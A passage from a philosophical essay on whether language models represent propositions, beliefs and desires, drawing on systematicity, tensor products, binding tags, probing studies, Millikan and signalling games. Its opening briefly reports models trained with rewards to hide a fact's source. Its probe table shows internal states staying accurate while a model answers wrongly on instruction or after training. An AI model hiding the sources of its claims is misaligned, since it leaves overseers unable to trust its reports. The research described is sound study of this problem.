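However, when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted a fact, the model gave it up more often if it came from the tag than if it had been implanted by document training. Some versions were also trained further, with rewards for not mentioning the tag, which may have taught them to hide where a fact came from without making them believe it more strongly. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact. So the experiment shows that a neural network can learn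 to use separate sentences in a role quite like belief, but not that it stores its ordinary knowledge in this way.

### Which belief did the work?

All these experiments test whether a model can gain or lose a fact. They don't show whether a model can use one belief while another relevant belief plays no part, as in the cases of Alice and Clouseau. Suppose a language model reads the butler's story, knows about both the hotel and the train, and concludes that he is lying. If we removed its knowledge of the train, it might reach the same conclusion from what it knows about the hotel, so the edit would not tell us whether it had originally relied on its knowledge of the train.

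This is Stich's objection to Clark, and it is a practical problem for anyone who studies language models. Holmov and colleagues note that when earlier researchers disabled one layer of a model, later layers partly compensated for the loss. A researcher can try to prevent this by changing one activation while holding the others at the values they had when the model first gave its answer. If changing the state about the train then altered the conclusion, and changing the state about the hotel did not, there would be good reason to say that the model had relied on the state about the train. But the researcher would first have to find such a state and show that it carries the proposition that the train is out of service, not just the word "train".

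## How a vector can carry a proposition

A researcher who knew which concepts were active in a network might still not know what the network represented. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, which could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Likewise, a network that processes the butler's story could register "hotel", "train" and "closed" without registering that the hotel is closed. To carry a proposition, a vector must encode how the concepts are combined as well as which concepts are active.

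### The challenge from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how human thoughts fit together. They began with language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because the tourist memorises each phrase separately. But a native speaker who understands "Bob loves Alice" also understands "Alice loves Bob".

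Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and held that thought has it too, so anyone who can think that Bob loves Alice can also think that Alice loves Bob. They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a single state without parts, the ability to think one would give us no reason to expect the ability to think the other.

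Everyone can agree that the proposition *Bob loves Alice* has parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about the vehicle, the inner state that carries the proposition. They thought that neural networks lacked vehicles with parts of this kind, unless a network was only carrying out a symbolic process, as a computer's circuits carry out a program. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, describes the result as a dilemma for anyone who offers neural networks as a rival to the language of thought. If the networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not a rival to it. The second outcome isn't a problem for someone who wants to know whether an AI system has beliefs, because a network that implements a language of thought still has inner sentences.

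Suppose the vector (1, 0) represents Bob and (0, 1) represents Alice. The simplest way to represent a sentence about both is to add their vectors, which gives (1, 1). But the sum is the same whether Bob loves Alice or Alice loves Bob. Adding a third vector for "loves" doesn't help, since that vector is also the same in both cases. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

### Fillers and roles

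In 1990, Paul Smolensky published a solution called tensor product representations. He treated a sentence as a set of fillers, such as Bob and Alice, each in a role. Here the roles are agent (the one who loves) and patient (the one who is loved). Each filler and each role has a vector. To put a filler in a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arrange the products in a grid. For example, a filler (*a*, *b*) in a role (*c*, *d*) gives the rows (*ac*, *ad*) and (*bc*, *bd*). We then add the grids together.

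If agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1), the two sentences come out differently:

| | Grid for the agent | Grid for the patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob loves Alice | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Alice loves Bob | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

To find the agent, we multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, and add the results. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives 1 and 0, which is Bob's vector; if they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, which is Alice's. We find the patient the same way, using the patient vector.

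The four numbers in a grid form an ordinary vector when laid end to end. A fuller version would give "loves" its own role. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, the method recovers every filler exactly. Otherwise, it can often still recover them fairly accurately. The method also makes the representations systematic, because a network equipped to build one of the two sums is also equipped to build the other.

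### Are the parts really there?

Bob and Alice are easy to see in the table but harder to see with other vectors. Let Bob and the agent role both be (1, 1), and let Alice and the patient role both be (1, −1). The grid for Bob as agent is then four 1s, and the grid for Alice as patient has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their sum, which represents "Bob loves Alice", has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the four 1s are no longer visible. The sum for "Alice loves Bob" has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −2).

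Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that the parts of such a sum are not really present. When someone writes "Bob loves Alice", the word "Bob" is on the page and can have effects of its own. In Smolensky's network, only the sum has to exist as a pattern of activation. The grid for Bob as agent may never occur, and something that doesn't occur can't cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted systematicity to follow from the design of the system. An engineer could build a network that represents *Bob loves Alice* but not *Alice loves Bob*, so they thought Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, not why minds must be.

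The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 that a whole can have parts without physically containing them the way a written word contains its letters. He thought it was enough to have reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back.

Van Gelder seems to be right about causation. A later unit that adds the two numbers in the bottom row of the sum would give 2 for "Bob loves Alice" and −2 for "Alice loves Bob". For "Bob loves Bob", the rows are (2, 0) and (2, 0), so it would give 2 again. The unit responds to who the agent is, whoever the patient is, and nothing has to extract Bob's vector first.

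Recovering the parts is a weak requirement by itself, though, because a clever enough procedure might extract things from a vector that contribute nothing to what the vector represents. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* stresses that a complex symbol must also get its meaning partly from the meanings of its parts, so that giving "loves" a different meaning would change the meaning of "Mary loves John".

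Van Gelder also did not show that a network's design guarantees systematicity. Such a guarantee matters for explaining why everyone who can have one of the two thoughts can have the other. It matters less for finding out what a particular language model represents, because we can examine that model and see whether training has made it systematic.

### Testing for roles in language models

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations. A model might handle both "Bob loves Alice" and "Alice loves Bob" correctly using vectors that have nothing in common, so researchers have to examine its vectors as well as its behaviour.

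In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky (2026), looked for tensor products in networks not designed to use them. They guessed which roles a network might be using and fitted a formula that combined fillers and roles in Smolensky's way, then stretched and rotated the result to match the network's vectors. They gave the formula's vectors to the part of the network that produces the output. If the output was still correct, the formula had captured what that part needed.

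They tried this first on small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its distances from the two ends of the list, the substitution produced the right answer on at least 99.98 per cent of test lists in all ten networks. It did badly when every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, so the method doesn't succeed with just any formula.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models. They took the vector that each model computed at the full stop after a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. The reconstruction was perfect, and remained perfect when they replaced these vectors with ones from a formula that used the roles subject, verb and object. This showed that the vectors had the structure, but not that the language models used it. To test whether they did,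 the researchers replaced one model's own representations of its input while it worked on problems in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They report that the behaviour of this model, GPT-OSS-20b, changed little.

They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from the role of describing the subject to the role of describing the object, the network behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

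The networks seem to combine words and roles in a consistent way. A formula fitted to sentences where "scientist" is never the subject also succeeded on sentences where it is. It should have failed if the networks had a separate, unstructured vector for each combination, such as *scientist as subject*.

But the roles are not always the ones needed to represent a proposition. In more complicated sentences, roles that recorded a word's position in the sentence fitted the full-stop vectors much better than grammatical roles did. "Bob loves Alice" and "Alice is loved by Bob" express the same proposition with the words in a different order. A vector that records word order represents the sentence, and the network still has to compute from it who loves whom.

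### Shared tags

A language model computes a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to represent a whole sentence in one vector. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", "Alice" and "Laos" have separate vectors, and the model needs some way to link them.

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a mechanism for linking entities to their attributes in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families. When a model reads that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, its vector for "Alice" is roughly the sum of a part that stands for Alice and a tag. The vector for "Laos" has a matching tag, and the vectors for "Bob" and "Peru" have a different matching pair. When researchers swap the tags on "Alice" and "Bob", the model answers as if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos.

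In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used these tags to read whole propositions from a 13-billion-parameter model. They trained simple probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods, then matched each country, occupation or food to the name whose tag fitted it best.

To find the part of the vectors that holds the tags, the researchers took a text about two people and moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged the vector for a name in one direction and the vector for a country in another, and looked for pairs of directions that restored the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions in each vector were enough. Swapping the contents of those dimensions between two people swapped their countries, even in texts about three people.

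The researchers fitted the probes only to simple English texts, each containing six propositions about two people. They then tested the probes on short stories and Spanish translations, and compared the results with the model's answers to direct questions. Each score below is the number of propositions that are both true and reported, divided by the number that are true, reported or both.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
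|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes found all six propositions and no false ones in 97 per cent of the simple texts, 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the Spanish stories. When something had made the model's answers wrong, the probes were much more accurate than those answers, so its internal states evidently still represented who lived where.

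A shared tag is more than an association between two particular contents, like the one most people have between salt and pepper, because any name can carry any tag. Changing Alice's tag links her to a different country but leaves the part of the vector that stands for her unchanged. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that thoughts needed this kind of recombination.

The tags don't encode how the two things are related. Feng and colleagues use a symmetric measure of whether two vectors belong together, and their probes assign the relation by the type of thing detected, so a country always means "lives in". If the text said that Alice had left Laos, the only proposition the probes could form from the two words would be that she lives there. In "Bob loves Alice", matching tags on the two names would show that they belong to the same fact, but not who loves whom. A model that understands the sentence must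 have some further way to mark the roles, which Feng and colleagues leave for later work to identify.

The method also has trouble with more than two people. In texts about three, the measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The measure partly reflects word order, but it also paired the right words in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so it isn't simply detecting sentence boundaries. A shared tag is therefore real structure, but less than a proposition has.

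### Negation, "and" and "or"

Propositions also combine. Someone who can think that the door is locked can think that it is not locked, or that it is locked and the light is on. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep what a sentence is about separate from whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

They gave models one or more assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or could be either. Suppose the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA". Doan and colleagues write +1 for a sentence that affirms an event and −1 for one that denies it. They write *m* = 1 if the two sentences concern the same event and *m* = 0 if they don't. The answer is then

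*m* × (sign of the assumption) × (sign of the claim)

where 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means that we can't tell. Here it is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If both sentences contain "did not", the answer is 1. If the claim is about PlaceB, the answer is 0 whatever the signs are.

Of seven models, three did well on all the behavioural tests. Doan and colleagues examined two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, by copying part of an activation vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose both sentences in the first run are affirmative and both in the second are negative, so the right answer in each run is "true". If the researchers copy only the sign of the claim from the second run into the first, the first run's answer should change to "false". If they accidentally copied the second run's answer instead, it would stay "true".

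They ran several checks like this and reported the worst result. For the sign of the claim, the answer changed as predicted in 88 per cent of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77 per cent in Phi-4 Mini. For the sign of the assumption, the figures were 70 and 68 per cent. So the models seem to represent negation separately, in a way that affects the answer, though the researchers didn't isolate it cleanly. The same parts of the vectors also worked for other ways of expressing negation.

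In *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026) report a similar result for "and". They could read the truth value of each half of a conjunction separately from that of the whole, and changing the representation of one half affected the truth value of the whole.

A vector that encodes simple properties need not encode each combination of them separately. Suppose we can read from an object's vector whether it is red, *x*, and whether it is round, *y*, where each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then "not red" is 1 − *x*. But "red and round" is *xy*, and no weighted sum of *x*, *y* and a constant equals *xy* in all four cases. A system can still compute *xy* by reading *x* and *y* and then multiplying them. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves more generally that if a system can read off every simple statement exactly,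 it can also evaluate every sentence built from those statements with words like "and" and "not", even when the compound property has no exact readout of its own.

"Or" can be simpler. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), a study of how models pick items from a list, reports that adding the vector for *find the fruit* to the vector for *find the vehicle* made a model look for something that was either a fruit or a vehicle. A plain sum loses the order of its parts, which doesn't matter here because "fruit or vehicle" means the same as "vehicle or fruit". It would matter for "if the door is locked, the light is on", which changes meaning when its parts are swapped.

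Models don't always make good use of these representations in their answers. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) cites an evaluation by Junias and Pacheco in which models did best with "and", worse with "or", and very badly when a compound statement was negated. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock examined whether training a model to be an assistant changes what it represents or only how it answers. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models didn't use this information in their answers until they were trained as assistants.

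### What a probe finds and what a network represents

If a probe can extract a fact that the network doesn't use, then a network doesn't represent a fact just because it can be read from the vector. A network trained on the board game Othello illustrates the difference between facts that can be read from a vector and facts that the network represents.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes that could predict from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc.

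Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can work out the board from the list of moves, so a vector that merely preserved the list would contain all the information about the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board itself, so its success would not show that the model had done so.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even when that board could not arise in a real game. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board, because it shows that later layers use the information the probe detected.

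The original probes were fairly complex, and simpler ones that took only a weighted sum of the activations did badly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked well when used to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. A black disc belongs to the current player only on black's turn, so the network's own content seems to be closer to *this disc is mine* than to *this disc is black*. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so successful probing for colour could easily have led researchers to attribute the wrong proposition.

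*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on two requirements for representation that other philosophers have proposed. A feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the system's behaviour towards that thing, and only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. The Othello network's record of the board meets both requirements, since a player needs to know where the discs are to choose a legal move. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss the view that a representation must be capable of error. On one account, training gives an internal state the function of tracking something, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so. A network that registered an empty square as occupied would then be mistaken about the square.

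Structure that looks convincing can fail these tests. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, discusses tags that a language model uses to keep track of people in a text. jackransome trained probes at two points in the model and found an orderly, interpretable shape at only one of them. But when jackransome intervened, the orderly shape had no causal role, while the structure at the other point had some.

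### Maps and possible worlds

The Othello network's record of the board could be a set of 64 small propositions, one for each square, or a map. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson used maps to argue that systematicity doesn't require inner sentences. Someone who can draw a mountain north of a river can also draw the river north of the mountain, by putting the same two symbols in different places. So maps have parts that recombine, though the parts aren't sentences.

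David Lewis suggested in 1994 that a representation is like language to the extent that parts of its content are the contents of its parts. By that measure, a map is partly like language. Its northern half shows how things are in the north, but no part of it shows only that the mountain is taller than the hill.

An ordinary map can't show that either the door is locked or the light is on, because it has to draw the door as locked or unlocked and the light as on or off. A collection of maps can, if it has one map for each arrangement in which at least one of the two is true. This leads to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's view that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds it allows.

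A vector could carry such content without having a part for each belief. Suppose a system stores a probability for each of four possibilities:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Door unlocked | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The system's credence that the door is locked is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and its credence that the light is on is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. It stores neither credence as a separate number. Suppose the system learns that if the door is locked, the light is on. This rules out the possibility that the door is locked and the light is off. The system rescales the other three probabilities to add up to 1, which makes them about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. Its credence that the door is locked falls to 0.82, and its credence that the light is on rises to 0.91. This single update adds a conditional belief and changes two other beliefs, and the system stores no sentence for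 any of them.

No system could work exactly this way on a larger scale, because a hundred yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. A network would have to store them compactly, for instance by treating most facts as independent of one another, which would again give separate facts separate parts.

Language models may not keep one complete map either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which people put objects in boxes and move them around. Probes on the last token of a 70-billion-parameter model did not consistently find the contents of all the boxes. The model might look up each box's contents only when needed, using information spread across many tokens. It could then answer every question about the boxes correctly without having a single state that a researcher could identify as representing all their contents.

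The main objection to possible-worlds content is that it misses fine differences between beliefs. It can distinguish a visitor's belief that the front door is locked from the belief that the fire exit is locked, even if one door is both, because they could have been different doors. But it treats all necessary truths as the same proposition, so it can't distinguish 23 × 17 = 391 from 391 ÷ 17 = 23, and a person or a language model can know the product and still get the division wrong.

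Stalnaker replied that someone who fails to see a mathematical truth is ignorant of something else, such as what a particular formula expresses. The formula could have expressed something different, so learning what it expresses rules out some worlds. Stalnaker and Lewis also suggested that one mind can hold several bodies of belief and use them for different purposes. Lewis said he had once believed that a certain street ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the conflict because he never used all three beliefs at once.

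Splitting a mind in this way explains how it can have information for one task and lack it for another. This fits a language model that answers a multiplication question correctly and the matching division question incorrectly. But to say which body of information the model used for each question, we have to distinguish the multiplication fact from the division fact, and both are true in the same possible worlds. An account of what such a model represents may therefore need structured propositions, which can distinguish the two facts, even if nothing inside the model looks like a sentence.

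## What makes a continuous state a belief or a desire

A vector that carries the proposition *the room is at 21 degrees* could be a record of the room's temperature or a target for it. The proposition is the same either way, so we can't tell a record from a target by examining how the vector encodes it. As with Anscombe's two lists, the difference is in how the system uses the vector.

### Causes and effects

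Chalmers groups most theories of what inner states represent around two principles. The information principle ties what a state represents to what causes it. For example, some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view, and did so in the environment where the animal's ancestors evolved. The use principle ties what a state represents to its effects. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

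"Carrying information" has stricter and looser definitions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that *p* only if it makes *p* certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make *p* more likely. On Dretske's definition, a state can't carry false information, which makes false beliefs hard to explain. He answered that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be wrong later.

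According to Chalmers, most philosophers doubt that either principle is enough on its own. The information principle works well for perception but badly for concepts such as addition and democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

These principles are mainly about content, but mode depends on causes and effects too. Chalmers cites a classic principle that to desire *p* is roughly to behave in ways that would make *p* true, provided one's beliefs are correct. This defines desire in terms of belief. We can also define belief in terms of desire, by saying that a system believes *p* when it acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if *p* were true. Neither definition can be used alone, but we can apply them together, much as we solve two equations for two unknowns.

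Suppose a woman flips the switch for a porch light that she can't see from the hall. Her action alone doesn't show whether she believes the light is off and wants it on, or believes it is on and wants it off. But if she has just come in past the lit porch, she probably believes the light is on and wants it off. We can infer her belief from the information she received, and then her desire from that belief and her action.

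### A heater with two numbers

A heater might store two real numbers, a temperature reading *x* and a target *g*, and set its output once an hour to 0.5(*g* − *x*). When *x* is 18 and *g* is 21, the output is 1.5. If each unit of output warms the room by one degree an hour and no heat escapes, the room reaches 19.5 degrees after an hour and 20.25 after two, and keeps getting closer to 21.

If the sun warms the room from 18 to 19 degrees, *x* rises to 19, *g* stays at 21 and the output falls to 1. If someone turns the dial up to 23, *g* changes, *x* stays at 18 and the output rises to 2.5. Evidence about the room changes *x* but not *g*, so *x* is belief-like. The heater's output brings the room to *g* as long as *x* is accurate, so *g* is desire-like. If the thermometer sticks at 18 when the room is at 20, *x* is mistaken. An open window that keeps the room at 15 stops the room from matching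 *g*, but doesn't make *g* mistaken.

We can see this only by looking at both the causes and the effects of each number. The target also carries information, because it always matches the position of the dial, so someone who looked only at its causes might take it for a belief about the dial. The output alone would show only that the two numbers are three degrees apart.

The two conditions can also conflict. Suppose an installer connects the output to a cooling unit by mistake. With *x* at 18 and *g* at 21, the machine cools the room, and the colder the room gets, the harder it cools. The reading still follows the temperature, but the output no longer brings the room to *g*. We could say that the machine aims at 21 degrees and is very bad at reaching it, but that would be like Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse account of the woman with the umbrella, in which she always chooses the worst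 way to get what she wants. A better reason to call *g* a target is that the designer meant it to be one.

Human desires do respond to evidence. A thirsty person who learns that the tap water is contaminated stops wanting to drink it. She still wants to quench her thirst safely, but her belief about how to do that has changed. So the contrast between *x* and *g* fits basic desires better than desires for a means to something else.

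### Mixing the two numbers, and losing one

Now suppose the heater stores the same information in two other units, *u* = *g* − *x* and *v* = *g* + *x*, and sets its output to 0.5*u*.

| | *x* | *g* | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 | 21 | 3 | 39 |
| The sun warms the room by a degree | 19 | 21 | 2 | 40 |
| Someone turns the dial up by a degree instead | 18 | 22 | 4 | 40 |

Both units change in both cases, so neither is belief-like or desire-like by itself. But the reading is still half of *v* − *u*, and the target is half of *v* + *u*. If we plot *u* and *v* as a point on a plane, each degree of warming moves the point by (−1, 1), and each degree on the dial moves it by (1, 1). A researcher who didn't know the design could find these two directions by warming the room with the dial fixed, then turning the dial with the temperature fixed. An earlier example used the same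 arithmetic to separate two contents, the door and the light, whereas here it separates two modes.

The output depends only on *u*, but the heater would also need *v* if it had to sound a frost alarm when the reading fell below 5. A reading of 4 with a target of 7 gives a *u* of 3, as does a reading of 18 with a target of 21, but the alarm should sound only in the colder room. Using one reading for several purposes makes it more like a belief, since a person who believes it is cold can use that belief to choose a coat as well as to turn up the heating.

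Finally, suppose we remove the alarm and *v*, so that the heater stores only *u*. Each degree of warming lowers *u* by 1, and each degree on the dial raises it by 1. The heater warms the room exactly as before. But *u* is 3 when the room is at 18 with a target of 21, and also when the room is at 15 with a target of 18. When the two-number heater's output was 1.5, an observer who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell which pair of numbers it stored, but this heater doesn't store a pair at all. Cooling the room by a degree changes its state in the same way as turning the dial up by a degree, so nothing inside it separates a belief about the temperature from a desire about it.

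So a system can have separate beliefs and desires without separate symbols for them, or even separate units. It does need components that can vary independently and that have the right causes and effects. Independence alone isn't enough, because a temperature reading and a humidity reading can vary independently and both are belief-like. A distributed network can meet both conditions, as the heater with *u* and *v* does.

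### States that describe and direct at once

The heater that stores only *u* resembles a kind of state that may be common in animals. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named such states after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her. The call describes, because it does its job only if there is food there, and it also directs, because its job is to make the chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to the running, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and inferring that they should go.

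Millikan distinguished descriptive from directive representations by what she called their proper functions. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what things of its type have done that explains why the type still exists. A thing may usually fail to perform its proper function. The eyeblink reflex, for instance, often occurs when nothing was going to enter the eye. A directive representation's function is to guide whatever uses it toward making its content true. Desires are directive even though most may never come true and some, such as the desire to square the circle, never could. A descriptive representation has to be true for whatever uses it to do its own job as designed. If someone wants to stay dry, her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her in this way only if the umbrella is there.

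A state's function explains mistakes that are puzzling if we consider only its present causes and effects. Once the heater's thermometer has stuck at 18, its reading no longer responds to the room's temperature. If we considered only its present causes, it would no longer count as a reading of the temperature. But if its function is to follow the temperature, it still counts as one, even though it is wrong.

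Millikan thought that states like the hen's call were more primitive than beliefs and desires, not combinations of the two. An animal with a pure belief has to store a fact it has no immediate use for and combine it with a goal later, so it needs some capacity for inference. Neither the chicks nor the heater that stores only *u* needs this capacity.

Human intentions may also both describe and direct. If someone intends to be in Leeds on Friday, her intention leads her to buy a train ticket and lets her plan the rest of the week around being away. Millikan suggested that a brain that already stored the plan to guide action would waste space by storing a copy as a prediction. The intention describes and directs the same thing, her being in Leeds on Friday, whereas the hen's call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come.

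Millikan's theory also challenges Searle's formula S(r), which treats mode and content as separate. She held that "content is an aspect of attitude", so one state can have a different content in each of two modes. A *u* of 3 means that the room is three degrees below the target when it is a description, and *warm the room by three degrees* when it is a direction. On this view, a researcher would need to determine the state's mode before determining what it is about.

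Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if theories like Millikan's hold that simple representations both describe and direct, they imply that all representations do, which would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the pushmi-pullyu category. If Artiga is right, such theories need some other way to distinguish an ordinary belief from the hen's call. Asking which components can vary independently would help, because *x* and *g* can vary independently of each other and *u* has no components that can, whatever theory of function we adopt.

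### When a signal becomes a report or a command

In 1969, Lewis noticed a similar ambiguity in simple models of communication called signalling games. Suppose one monkey sees either a leopard or a snake and makes one of two calls. A second monkey, which can't see the animal, hears the call and either climbs a tree or looks around. Both monkeys gain a point if the second climbs for a leopard or looks around for a snake.

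The calls have no meaning at the start, but the players can learn a code. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes a model in which the caller has an urn for each animal, with a ball for each call. The caller draws a ball at random from the urn for the animal it sees and makes the matching call. The listener has an urn for each call, with a ball for each act, and draws its response in the same way. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time. Eventually the caller may use one call for leopards and the other for snakes, and the listener may climb when it hears the first and look around when it hears the second.

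But the leopard call could mean either "There's a leopard" or "Climb!", because the leopard and the climbing always occur together. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says the meanings that evolve in such games seem to be hybrids of assertion and command.

In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007), the players also choose whether to deliberate. This follows Lewis's suggestion that a signal is a command if the sender has to work out what to do and the receiver just acts, and a report if the receiver has to work it out. In Huttegger's first model, one situation rewards deliberation only by the sender and the other only by the receiver. Every simulated population ended up with one signal of each kind.

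A second model gives the players half a point when they choose the right act but the wrong player deliberates. About 80 per cent of populations still developed both kinds of signal. In the rest, the same side deliberated in every situation. As the half point is raised towards a full point, it matters less who deliberates, and the distinction between the two kinds of signal becomes less important. Huttegger therefore treats how directly a signal is linked to action as a matter of degree.

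Some animal signals seem to fit this account. Vervet monkeys usually run up trees when they hear another monkey's alarm call for a leopard, but stand up and look around when they hear the one for a snake. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a nearby ground predator and the "ground" call for a distant bird. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call is a command to act immediately and the "ground" call is a report that leaves time to decide.

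Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that each signal in Huttegger's game still carries perfect information about both the situation and the act. As Chen explains, Zollman's own game has two receivers who must do different things. For example, a lookout on a boat might signal to two sailors, Ann and Ben. If the wind comes from the left, Ann should go left and Ben right, and if it comes from the right, they should do the opposite. The lookout could shout "wind from the left" to both, and each would know where to go. This signal carries information about the wind, but we can't tell which act it leads to unless we know who heard it. The lookout could instead shout "left" to Ann and "right" to Ben. "Left" then determines what its hearer does, but carries no information about the wind unless we know who heard it. With a second receiver, a signal no longer has to match both one situation and one act,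 much as storing a second number separates the heater's reading from its target.

Chen points out that neither game has a separate marker of mode like the one that distinguishes "The door is closed" from "Close the door", which have the same content. In Chen's game, the sender sees whether A holds and whether B holds, the receiver sees only whether C holds, and each message has two parts. When A holds, knowing whether B holds is enough to choose the right act, but otherwise the receiver also has to consider C. In some of the players' learned codes, one part of the message tracks A and the other tracks B. Chen interprets the part that tracks A as marking whether the message is a command, which settles what to do, or a report, which doesn't.

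Only about a third of the simulations that reached a perfect code produced one like this. In the other codes, the same second part could mean B after one first part and not-B after the other. The players did equally well with these codes, so success alone doesn't show that a system marks mode separately from content. Chen also accepts that one could interpret the marker as just another report, namely that A holds.

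### Could predictions replace desires?

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that the brain needs only one kind of state to serve as both belief and desire, a view Clark defends in *Beyond desire?* (2019). According to the predictive-processing theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and tries to reduce its errors. It can do this by changing its predictions to fit the world or by acting to make them true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses the example of a hungry rat pressing a lever for food. On this theory, the rat expects not to be hungry, so it expects to press the lever, and this expectation causes it to press.

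Whether a prediction changes or leads to action depends on its precision, the weight the brain gives it relative to the evidence. Suppose someone's hand is 30 centimetres from a mug and her brain predicts that it is already at the mug. If the prediction has weight *w* and the evidence from her senses has weight 1 − *w*, the brain estimates that her hand has moved 30*w* centimetres. When *w* is 0.1, the estimate is 3 centimetres, so the prediction has mostly changed to match the evidence. When *w* is 0.9, the estimate is 27 centimetres, and her reflexes move her hand until the evidence matches the prediction. On this account, the same prediction can be a belief at one time and a desire at another.

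Yon and colleagues object that a single prediction can't both move the hand and track where it is. Because the weights on the prediction and the sensory evidence always add up to 1, a brain that gives the prediction enough weight to move the hand must largely ignore evidence of where the hand is. Yet people can monitor a reaching movement and correct it if something disturbs it, which requires the brain to register where the hand is while aiming for somewhere else. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire, but argue that others must. They also point out that people with an addiction can crave a drug that they expect not to enjoy.

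Critics have asked why an agent that only wants to avoid errors doesn't stay in a dark room, where it could predict everything perfectly. One reply is that the agent also predicts that its stomach will be full, and keeps predicting this as it gets hungrier, so it has to find food. Similarly, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, explain desire through "first priors", predictions that take priority over others.

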